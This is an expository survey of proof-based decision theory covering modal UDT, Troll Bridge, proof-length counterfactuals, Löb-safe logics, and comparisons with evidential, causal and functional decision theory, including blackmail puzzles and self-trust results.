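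Modal UDT accepts "action a yields u" exactly when U() returns u in every model in which A() returns a. If the agent doesn't actually take a, all of these models are nonstandard, because A() doesn't return a in the ordinary numbers. In Fallenstein's variant, the agent takes action 1 only in models that contain a false "proof" that it doesn't, and action 1 yields 0 in exactly those models.

The same behavior is harmless in the original 5-and-10 problem. An agent that tests taking 5 first also takes 5 only at world 0 there, but U() returns 5 for that action at every world. In the variant, the payoff depends on the one fact that distinguishes world 0 from reality.

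An outside judge who relies on the same conditionals will not notice the mistake. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein calls a counterfactual first-person if an agent considers it while deciding, and third-person if someone else uses it to judge what the agent should have done. Under the proposed test for third-person counterfactuals, action a leads to outcome u if PA proves A() = a → U() = u and does not prove A() ≠ a.

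This test can fail to give an answer in two ways. If PA proves A() ≠ a, then no model of PA has A() = a. This happens when one asks what the program `return 3` would have got from action 1. If PA doesn't prove that action a leads to any particular outcome, then the outcome differs between models where A() = a, as it does for defection in modal UDT's game against FairBot.

If every action leads to some outcome by this test, modal UDT takes the action that leads to the best one, because its search finds no proof of anything better and stops at that outcome at the latest. Fallenstein calls such a case fully informative. The variant is fully informative because action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5. By this standard, modal UDT behaves optimally there, even though it gets 5 when 10 was available.

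A commenter suggested the judge could add any true sentence to PA as an axiom, as long as the larger theory did not rule out the action. This doesn't change the verdict on action 1, because the agent takes action 1 at only one of the worlds. Every theory the judge may use has to allow for that world, and action 1 yields 0 there.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent. Demski tells it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. It could wade through the stream instead, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the logical version, the troll strikes exactly if PA is inconsistent:

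```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        if PA proves "0 = 1": return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so a program that simply crosses gets 10. Modal UDT stays off the bridge and gets 0 if it tests crossing before staying. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". The following argument can take place inside PA:

1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
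2. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses only if it first finds a proof that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows that PA proves "crossing yields 10", since the antecedent is refutable. This is the first sentence the agent tests. PA can verify that the test succeeds, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
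5. By steps 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll strikes, and U() = −10.

So PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds this proof and the proof that staying yields 0, but no proof that crossing yields anything better.

Demski's original presentation skips step 4, which readers worked out in the comments. It also applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses. Applying the theorem under an assumption is not valid in general, as one commenter showed, because it would let PA prove (□Q → Q) → Q for every sentence Q. With "0 = 1" as Q, PA would prove its own inconsistency. The argument is sound if P includes the assumption that the agent crosses, as it does here.

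Demski objects to the agent's certainty, not its decision. A proof-based agent cannot prove its own logic consistent, so it makes sense that it won't cross a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. But one would expect the agent not to know what would happen if it crossed, and instead it has a proof that the bridge would explode.

### How far the argument depends on the code

The world-by-world method gives the agent's behaviour for both search orders:

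| World | Crossing tested first | Payoff | Staying tested first | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cross | −10 | stay | 0 |
| 1 | stay | 0 | cross | 10 |
| 2 onwards | stay | 0 | cross | 10 |

At world 0 the agent takes whichever action it tests first. If it tests crossing first, it crosses in the one world where the troll strikes, so "crossing yields 10" is not provable. If it tests staying first, it does not cross at world 0, so "crossing yields 10" holds at every world, PA proves it, and the agent crosses. Step 4 of the proof fails for the agent that tests staying first, because PA would have to prove that the earlier test had not already made it stay.

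The universe program with payoffs 10, 0 and 5 that showed the need for stronger axioms is Troll Bridge with different numbers. Modal UDT's refusal to cross likewise depends on testing action 1 first. Both problems are provably extensional, so the optimality theorem applies to them. An agent that tests crossing first will cross if it searches for proofs in PA+1, but a troll that strikes if PA+1 is inconsistent will stop it again.

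A commenter on *Troll Bridge* had raised a similar objection about the "else" clause at the end of the agent's code, which sets what the agent does when its searches fail. The argument fails if the default is to cross. Demski replied that if an agent is sensible only with the right default, someone has to explain how to choose that default in advance. Demski also replied that the troll can be fitted to the agent, because it is meant to punish agents that cross for a dumb reason, and what counts as dumb depends on the agent. For an agent that crosses by default, Demski proposed a troll that also strikes when the agent reaches its "else" clause, but had not checked the proof for this version in detail.

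For modal UDT, a suitable troll is one that strikes if PA proves that the agent does not cross. With this troll, Troll Bridge becomes Fallenstein's variant with payoffs of 10, 0 and −10. An agent that tests crossing first crosses only at world 0, and an agent that tests staying first crosses only at world 1. The troll strikes in both cases, so neither agent crosses in reality.

If PA is sound, this troll never strikes anyone, since PA proves "the agent does not cross" only about agents that stay away. The agent therefore misses the payoff of 10 only because of its own proof. So although the troll is fitted to the agent, this differs from an evil problem, in which modal UDT provably gets the lower payoff whatever it does. The same troll also works against both search orders.

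Demski describes the result as a catch-22. The chicken rule, whether explicit or built into the search order, makes an agent cross in the worlds where crossing is disastrous. But dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are a much more common problem than trolls.

### Judging an untaken action by the length of proofs

PA often proves several conditionals about an action that the agent does not take, and the sensible one tends to have the shortest proof. In the 5-and-10 problem, "taking 10 yields 10" follows from a line of U(), whereas "taking 10 yields 0" needs a longer proof that uses Löb's theorem. At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that, in general, if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ would have happened had φ been true.

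Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. Nobody has a definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, though some cases are clear. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the empty box is a legitimate consequence of two-boxing, whether or not the player two-boxes. The conjecture also doesn't specify what "much shorter" means or which proof system to use. Most people at the workshop felt that the conjecture could not be right, but after many failed attempts to refute it they named it the "trolljecture".

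Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture in its title with a universe program, U(), that returns 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent, 0 for action 1 if PA is inconsistent, and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA proves in two steps that action 1 yields 0. First, if the agent takes action 1, its search for a proof has succeeded. Second, a successful search would let PA prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent PA can do, so U() returns 0.

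PA does not prove the opposite, that action 1 yields something other than 0, because at world 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Only the conditional that action 1 yields 0 has a proof, so on any reading of "much shorter" the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1. It also implies that PA would have been inconsistent. Intuitively, if the agent had taken action 1, PA would still have been consistent and the agent would have got 10.

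One could object that the example is too strange for intuition to be a guide, but Eisenstat answers that the proof's first step reasons backwards from effect to cause. The search's success would cause the agent to take action 1, and the proof infers that success from the action. The inference is valid, but people don't reason this way about what an action would lead to. In a causal model, one imagines a different action by cutting its links to its causes and then following only its effects. Eisenstat concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of this operation for logical facts.

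The conjecture also fails if both conditionals have proofs. Suppose the agent only searches proofs of length at most n. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10 by simulating the agent and showing that it takes action 2. That proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only like log n.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by adding the facts one wants to keep fixed as premises. The premises are now "PA is consistent" and A() = 1, which contradict each other and so prove everything. But they prove U() = 10 in a few lines, while a proof of U() = 0 seems to need Gödel's second theorem to reach a contradiction first. The shorter proof gives the intuitive answer here and in Fallenstein's variant, but Eisenstat then found a counterexample to this version too. The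 later *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, but has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation.

### Whether the agent's reasoning is mad

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. One put it in ordinary words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic proves its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and I had better not cross.

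Demski agreed that this is not obviously pathological, but objected that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. Demski also objected that the agent rejects crossing because crossing would show it to be insane, even though crossing is insane only because the agent rejects it. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees a checkmate in four moves that begins by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the rest, and so rejects the winning move.

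The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful with moves that attract bad players. Demski conceded that expecting further mistakes after a move that already looks bad can be sensible, but not if the expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks bad. Demski also allowed that the proof-based agent may be reasoning sensibly, since it never takes a risk it can't prove safe unless something has gone wrong with it. This defense doesn't apply to an agent that weighs probabilities, and Demski bases the stronger case on a version of the problem for such agents.

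Another defender argued that an agent that can't prove PA consistent must take seriously the possibility that anything might make PA inconsistent, even a ball that both stops and keeps rolling. Demski answered that this confuses contradictions in the world with contradictions provable in PA. PA proves that no ball does both, so an agent that reasons in PA is certain that the world contains no contradictions, although it can't prove that no proof in PA reaches one.

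A third commenter proposed separating what an observer should infer from how the agent should decide. On this view, someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent should not use that inference to decide, because it should consider only what crossing would cause.

The two search orders support this division. The bridge and the troll are the same for both agents, yet PA proves that crossing yields −10 for one and 10 for the other. An observer can therefore use the conditional to learn about which worlds the agent crosses in, but it is a poor guide to the bridge itself. Demski thinks the case against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to treat PA's consistency as under its control. Defenders of the theory have said it is reasonable,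 and they can point out that the agent's theorem is true. But modal UDT gets 0 when it tests crossing first, while the program that always crosses gets 10.

### Loosening the logic

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent that reasons logically "but with some looseness". The looseness can happen to block the Troll Bridge proof, but it seems unprincipled, because improving the agent's logic would then make its decisions much worse. Demski still favours a form of this idea in the comments on *Troll Bridge*. There, the agent learns from experience what its actions lead to, and it may keep an expectation that conflicts with a proof about an action it does not take.

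A more systematic approach is to choose a logic in which Löb's theorem fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) does this for logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". The standard versions satisfy the three provability conditions, so once self-reference is allowed, Löb's theorem holds in them and they become contradictory. For example, the usual logic of belief has an axiom that agents never believe a contradiction. Agents also believe this axiom, so by the argument behind Gödel's second theorem they believe 0 = 1.

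Ahrenbach replaces condition 3, which here means that whoever believes P also believes that they believe P, with the weaker requirement that agents believe P only if their beliefs leave open that they know P. A small model shows that Löb's theorem then fails for belief. Suppose the agent considers only one world possible, and P is false there. The agent does not believe P, so "if I believe P, then P" is true at that world. The agent therefore believes this conditional without believing P.

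Agents in Ahrenbach's logic believe that their own beliefs are consistent. If the troll in Troll Bridge strikes only agents with inconsistent beliefs, an agent using this logic can conclude that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. Ahrenbach does not discuss Troll Bridge, so this is an inference from the logic.

The change creates a serious problem for a proof-based agent. PA proves condition 3 about its own proofs, so the box can no longer mean "provable in PA", and the agent would need another account of what its search does. The change also leaves a contradiction in the logic of knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that agents know every theorem. Suppose a sentence S is equivalent to "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, S would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know S. This proves S, and by the rule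 the agent then knows S, which is a contradiction. The argument is a form of the knower paradox and does not use condition 3. It does not apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

Without Löb's theorem, the proof that two FairBots cooperate also fails. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with a Löb-safe logic would cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He presents the approach as a complement to Critch's bounded agents, which depend on the theorem.

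## How the procedure compares with evidential, causal and updateless decision theory

Critics of evidential decision theory (EDT) object that it recommends avoiding harmless actions because taking them would be bad news. Modal UDT seems to make the same mistake when it stays off the troll's bridge because crossing would show that PA is inconsistent. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that the two mistakes have the same source, because proof-based decision theory is essentially a version of EDT.

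### Two ways of supposing an action

*Functional Decision Theory* writes the main theories of rational choice as versions of one formula. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of

P(o, supposing a) × (utility of o).

The theories disagree about what it means to suppose a. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), which is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. The proof-based agent has no probabilities and asks whether PA proves A() = a → U() = u. PA proves this conditional exactly when PA with A() = a as an extra axiom proves U() = u, so this agent also supposes an action by adding it to what it already accepts:

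| | EDT | Proof-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | a probability distribution P | the axioms of PA |
| Supposes action a by | conditioning P on a | adding A() = a as an axiom |
| Values a at | the sum of P(o \| a) × (utility of o) | the number u for which U() = u is now provable |
| Breaks down if | P(a) = 0 | PA proves A() ≠ a |

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls the shared idea the "inferential theory" of counterfactuals, which says that an agent should work out the consequences of an action the same way it works out the consequences of new information. An agent that reasons with probabilities conditions on the information, and one that reasons in a formal system adds it as an axiom.

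The procedure and EDT also assign the same values wherever both apply. Suppose P assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA. If PA proves A() = a → U() = u, and P(a) is above zero, then P(U() = u | a) = 1, so EDT values a at u. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs A(), both agents value one-boxing at 1,000,000 and two-boxing at 1,000.

EDT and the proof-based procedure also both break down for actions the agent is certain not to take. EDT can't evaluate such an action because doing so requires dividing by zero, whereas the proof-based agent can prove that the action would lead to any outcome at all.

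*Functional Decision Theory* describes an EDT agent that can take $1 or $100 and is certain it will take the $1. The paper's formula for EDT ignores actions with probability zero, so the agent takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that suitable prior beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything in this way. The milder alternative to the chicken rule, where an agent ignores actions that PA proves it won't take, had the same fault.

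A little uncertainty doesn't help, as with the damaged circuit in the 5-and-10 problem. In the paper's "cosmic ray problem", there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise do, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. It therefore values taking the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. Its belief is accurate, as are the proof-based agent's beliefs when it takes the 5 in the 5-and-10 problem.

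### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the standard case against EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000.

Suppose the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining as a sure sign of its absence. EDT then values smoking at 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 and abstaining at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, so the agent abstains. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends smoking, because the choice has no effect on the lesion and smoking is worth an extra 1,000 either way.

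Demski matches the parts of this problem with those of Troll Bridge:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden fault | a lesion | an inconsistency in PA |
| What the fault makes the agent do | smoke | cross |
| Harm that the fault causes | cancer | the troll blows up the bridge |
| The agent's conclusion | smoking means cancer, so abstain | crossing means an explosion, so stay |

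The smoking lesion is a weak example against EDT on its own. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT says that the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke. An agent that notices this desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives it no more. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would not exist. They reject EDT but still recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

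Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Its agent knows its own code and payoffs completely, and the link between crossing and disaster is a theorem about that code, so more self-knowledge doesn't remove the link. The comparison is limited, however, because an EDT agent can learn a correlation from medical statistics, whereas a proof-based agent acts only on connections that it can prove or that a programmer has given it as axioms.

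### Weighing a risk

A proof-based agent can handle chances if the programmer writes them into U() and has it return an expected utility. But the agent can't weigh its own uncertainty about mathematics. Its choice depends only on what it can prove about each action's consequences, so an unproved proposition has no effect even if it is almost certainly true. For this reason, Demski accepted the agent's decision to stay off the bridge. An agent that weighs probabilities should be able to cross if it thinks the danger is small enough.

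It turns out that it doesn't. Suppose the agent is certain of everything PA proves, assigns probability zero to everything PA refutes, and runs this program:

```
def A():
    if P(cross) == 0: return "cross"
    if P(stay) == 0: return "stay"
    return the action with the higher expected utility given that action,
        or "stay" if the two are equal
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule, which keeps the conditional probabilities well defined. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. The payoffs are again 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying and −10 for the explosion. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". PA can carry out the following argument:

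1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X, so if P(crossing) is above zero, it expects −10 from crossing. It expects 0 from staying. It therefore did not cross because of the comparison in the last line.
3. So it crossed because of the first line. The troll strikes, and U() = −10.
4. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays and gets 0. A program that simply crosses gets 10.

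The argument uses only the fact that the explosion is worse than staying, so the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion had utility −0.000001 instead of −10. An agent that weighed the risk would assign some probability p to crossing for the wrong reason, and would value crossing at 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p. This is positive unless p is above about 99.99999%. The proof-based agent's valuation doesn't depend on p, because it has a proof that crossing brings the worst outcome.

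In Demski's later essay, a problem is a genuine Troll Bridge only if the agent refuses to cross whatever it initially believes about PA. Refusing because it thought PA was probably inconsistent wouldn't be strange. The argument doesn't require the agent to know every theorem. According to Demski, the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

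One might expect an agent to learn that the bridge is safe by crossing it occasionally. Many learning programs explore this way, and Demski connects the practice to the chicken rule through a series of small changes. In the last two rules, ε is a small number such as 0.01.

- If PA proves that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
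- With probability ε, take an action at random.

The first two rules are equivalent if the agent gives a positive probability to everything that PA doesn't refute. The third extends the second to actions the agent has taken too rarely to know much about. The fourth replaces the agent's probabilities with an outside source of randomness. The chicken rule leaves every action logically possible, so the agent can reason about each one, and exploration gives the agent experience of every action.

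Agents of this kind often use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor is a simulated market in which many trading programs bet on statements, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that such an agent can fail the 5-and-10 problem if it does not explore. A trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the 10 would turn out badly, and these bets count only if the agent takes the 10. The agent relies on the prices and takes the 5, which cancels the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

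The post describes this as another form of the spurious proof problem. A commenter replied that inductors could solve this example if they were certain of everything already proved, since the payoffs are easy to prove. The difficulty remains when the agent has to learn the payoffs from experience because it lacks the computing power to prove them.

With exploration, the agent learns to take the 10 almost always. But an exploring agent occasionally takes bad actions, and one of them could be disastrous. The chicken rule doesn't carry this risk if PA is sound, because the rule is then never triggered.

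Exploration can also lead the agent to learn the worse action. The post changes the problem so that the agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor uses the same inductor as the agent, so neither can predict when the agent will explore. The prediction therefore doesn't change when the agent explores, and taking the 10 then brings slightly more than taking the 5. As a result, the agent learns to take the 10 and loses the large reward. A proof-based agent whose predictor runs its code avoids this mistake because it can prove that the prediction matches its action.

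In Demski's version of Troll Bridge for exploring agents, the troll strikes if the agent crosses to explore or if PA is inconsistent. The proof is nearly the same. If PA proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent still crosses, then either the agent is exploring or PA is inconsistent. The troll strikes in both cases, so by Löb's theorem, crossing again yields −10.

Demski claims, without proving it, that the same happens to an exploring agent that uses logical induction and faces the bridge repeatedly. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

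The troll can still mislead an agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs, by striking whenever the agent explores. But if the agent starts out confident that crossing is good, it crosses without exploring, receives 10 and keeps crossing. The failure depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so Demski does not count it as a true case of Troll Bridge.

### Evidential blackmail

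The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, supports it, since several other theories also recommend one-boxing. A problem devised by Soares and Fallenstein is a better test, because both CDT and its main rival in this debate, functional decision theory, recommend a different action from EDT.

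An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts how the agent would respond to a certain message. The message asks for $100 million and explains that the researcher sends it only in two cases:

- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
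- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

In the notation used for earlier problems, with amounts in millions and A() as the agent's response to the message, the problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    pays = (A() == "pay")
    message = (scandal != pays)      # exactly one of the two is true
    total = 0
    if scandal: total = total - 150
    if message and pays: total = total - 100
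    return total
```

When the message arrives, EDT conditions on it and on each possible response. Given the message, paying implies that there is no scandal and the agent loses 100, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and it loses 150. So the agent pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

A proof-based agent can make the same mistake. Let its theory be PA with the added axiom that the message was sent, and let the theory leave open whether there is a scandal. It then proves two conditionals:

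- A() = "pay" → U() = −100
- A() = "refuse" → U() = −150

The implicit chicken rule prevents a spurious proof of a better outcome. For example, the theory could prove that paying yields 0 only by proving that the agent doesn't pay, and the search would then make the agent pay. But the theory is true in the case where the agent pays and there is no scandal, so it can't prove that the agent doesn't pay. A similar argument rules out a spurious proof about refusing. The agent therefore acts on the first conditional and pays.

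The researcher can foresee this and so sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. The agent's expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million on average.

The result changes if the agent chooses a policy for responding to the message without assuming that the message has arrived:

| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
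|---|---|---|
| No scandal | message arrives, −100 | no message, 0 |
| Scandal | no message, −150 | message arrives, −150 |

If the text of U() specifies that there is no scandal, a search over policies finds that refusing yields 0 and paying yields less, so the agent refuses. If the text specifies that there is a scandal, the two policies tie and the agent's choice depends on the search order.

But if U() doesn't settle whether there is a scandal, PA can't prove which outcome either policy leads to, and the agent falls back on its default. The programmer can avoid this difficulty with risk by having U() return the average over the two cases. PA then proves that paying yields −100.2 and refusing yields −0.6, so the agent refuses.

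An EDT agent that chose its policy before receiving the message would compare the same two averages and also refuse. So both the probabilistic and the proof-based agents go wrong because they take the message as given when they evaluate their responses. Before the message arrives, an ordinary EDT agent would pay to block all mail from the researcher, because it can foresee how it would respond.

The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of the problem with a threat of termites instead of the scandal, and notes that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and knows that it will pay.

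Choosing policies does not help if the troublesome fact is a theorem instead of an observation. *Operationalizing FDT* describes an agent that finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. A proof-based agent could derive that it will survive if it burns the money and die if it keeps it, so it would burn the money. It cannot leave this fact out of its assumptions, as it could with a message, because the fact follows from the axioms.

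### Policies, actions and the theory's names

The procedure has several names, partly because its inventors regarded it as a version of updateless decision theory (UDT). One is "modal UDT", sometimes shortened to MUDT, after the modal logic of provability. Soares and Fallenstein use "proof-based UDT" for an algorithm that, like modal UDT, tests outcomes from best to worst, but considers policies instead of single actions. The two algorithms coincide if the agent observes nothing before it acts, because a policy is then just an action.

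Demski prefers the name "proof-based decision theory" because the theory "isn't centrally a UDT", and also calls it "proof-based EDT". The blackmail problem shows the distinction between proof-based and updateless reasoning. One can run the proof search over actions with the observations as axioms, or over policies without them. Both versions search for proofs in the same way, but only the second is updateless.

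Soares and Fallenstein use another blackmail problem to separate the two ideas behind UDT. A researcher can release a computer virus that costs both the researcher and the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent using a version of CDT that chooses policies refuses to pay, so the researcher never releases the virus.

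In a harder variant, the researcher bases the prediction on an old copy of the agent's source code. CDT recommends paying even when applied to policies, because the agent's present choice has no causal effect on what the old copy would do. Proof-based UDT first looks for a policy that provably leads to a loss of 0. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the old copy refuses too, and the researcher does not release the virus. The agent finds a proof of this and refuses. To do so, it must not only choose between policies but also recognise that two runs of the same program give the same answer.

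### Cutting links instead of adding assumptions

Causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention, cutting the action's links to its causes and following only its effects. In Judea Pearl's formulation, these links are arrows in a graph. In the scandal problem, no arrow leads from paying to the scandal, so paying doesn't change the probability the agent assigns to the scandal and only loses $100 million.

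Functional decision theory (FDT) also intervenes, but on a different fact. It sets the output of the agent's decision function, and this changes everything that depends on that output, including the predictions of anyone who has worked it out. The three rules differ only in what follows the bar:

| Theory | Choose the action a with the highest |
|---|---|
| EDT | E(utility \| action = a) |
| CDT | E(utility \| do(action = a)) |
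| FDT | E(utility \| do(output of my decision function = a)) |

Here E means expected value and do(…) marks an intervention. FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the decision function, and it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion doesn't depend on that function. It also refuses to pay the researcher who knows about the scandal.

A proof-based agent combines features of EDT and FDT. The sentence A() = a describes the output of a program, wherever that program runs, which is also the fact that FDT changes. But the agent assumes the sentence and accepts everything that follows from it, including what it implies about the causes of its action, as EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters of FDT hope to define it in a similar way, by conditioning on a logical fact. This would require a satisfactory definition of probabilities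 conditional on a false mathematical statement, which nobody has.

Interventions would solve Troll Bridge, because an agent that held PA's consistency fixed while it varied its action would expect to cross safely. But FDT needs a graph that shows which mathematical facts depend on which others, and Yudkowsky and Soares call how to find this graph perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A proof-based agent needs only the text of U() and a list of axioms.

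*Operationalizing FDT* separates two choices about what an agent does when it supposes that its decision function gives a certain output. The agent can cut the links to whatever determined that output or leave them alone, and it can forget what it has observed about the output's consequences or continue to assume it. EDT neither cuts the links nor forgets. The post argues that an agent must forget in order to do well when its observations already depend on its decision, but finds it unclear whether the agent should also cut the links. Its proposed definition still relies on intuition to draw the graph.

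Demski's own proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* falls between EDT and CDT. Demski argues that an agent's expectations about its actions should equal its conditional expectations, as EDT requires, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it was sure to lose. But Demski rejects the inferential theory because almost any version of it fails Troll Bridge. Demski instead proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in reality without the agent calculating one from the other.

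Suppose an agent of this kind expects 10 from crossing. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the agent's conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its separate expectation could stay at 10, and it would still cross. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore no longer make crossing bad. PA then can't prove □X → X in this way, and the argument from Löb's theorem fails. Since PA doesn't prove that crossing is bad, both expectations can remain at 10, and the agent crosses safely. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that forms its expectations in this way.

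### What *Understanding Trust* keeps and drops

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to conditional expectations instead of using proof search. They ask when an agent that could rewrite itself would not want to change how it makes decisions. Earlier work on this question studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same theory, because PA doesn't in general prove that whatever it proves is true. Demski and colleagues therefore use expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that this obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

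They keep the evidential way of supposing an action, by conditioning on a sentence that means "I do a", and avoid explicit notions of causality. They also keep updatelessness, and the agent calculates every expectation with the beliefs it had before it observed anything. They study two versions of UDT, both due to Wei Dai:

- *UDT 1.0* looks at the observation it has received and chooses the response a with the highest value of E(utility | my policy responds to this observation with a).
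- *UDT 1.1* chooses the whole policy π with the highest value of E(utility | my policy is π).

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green both times. UDT 1.0 may press red if it expects its other choice to be red, because red would then probably earn $5 and green would probably earn nothing.

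The main result for UDT 1.1 is that it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself in a fair world, meaning one where a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For every policy that involves rewriting the agent, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the two have the same expected utility. The same result for UDT 1.0 needs further assumptions to exclude coordination failures like the one with the buttons.

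An agent that gives up proof search can still go wrong because of Löb's theorem. The agent in the probabilistic Troll Bridge does so even though it maximises expected utility, because it is certain of whatever it proves. The results in *Understanding Trust* also need probabilities for statements about the agent's own calculations, and Demski and colleagues propose to start from logical induction.

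This conflicts with updatelessness, because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary. An agent that followed the policy that looked best at the start would be relying on beliefs formed after very little computation. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* had already listed combining logical inductors with updatelessness as an unsolved problem, and Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about how to solve it.
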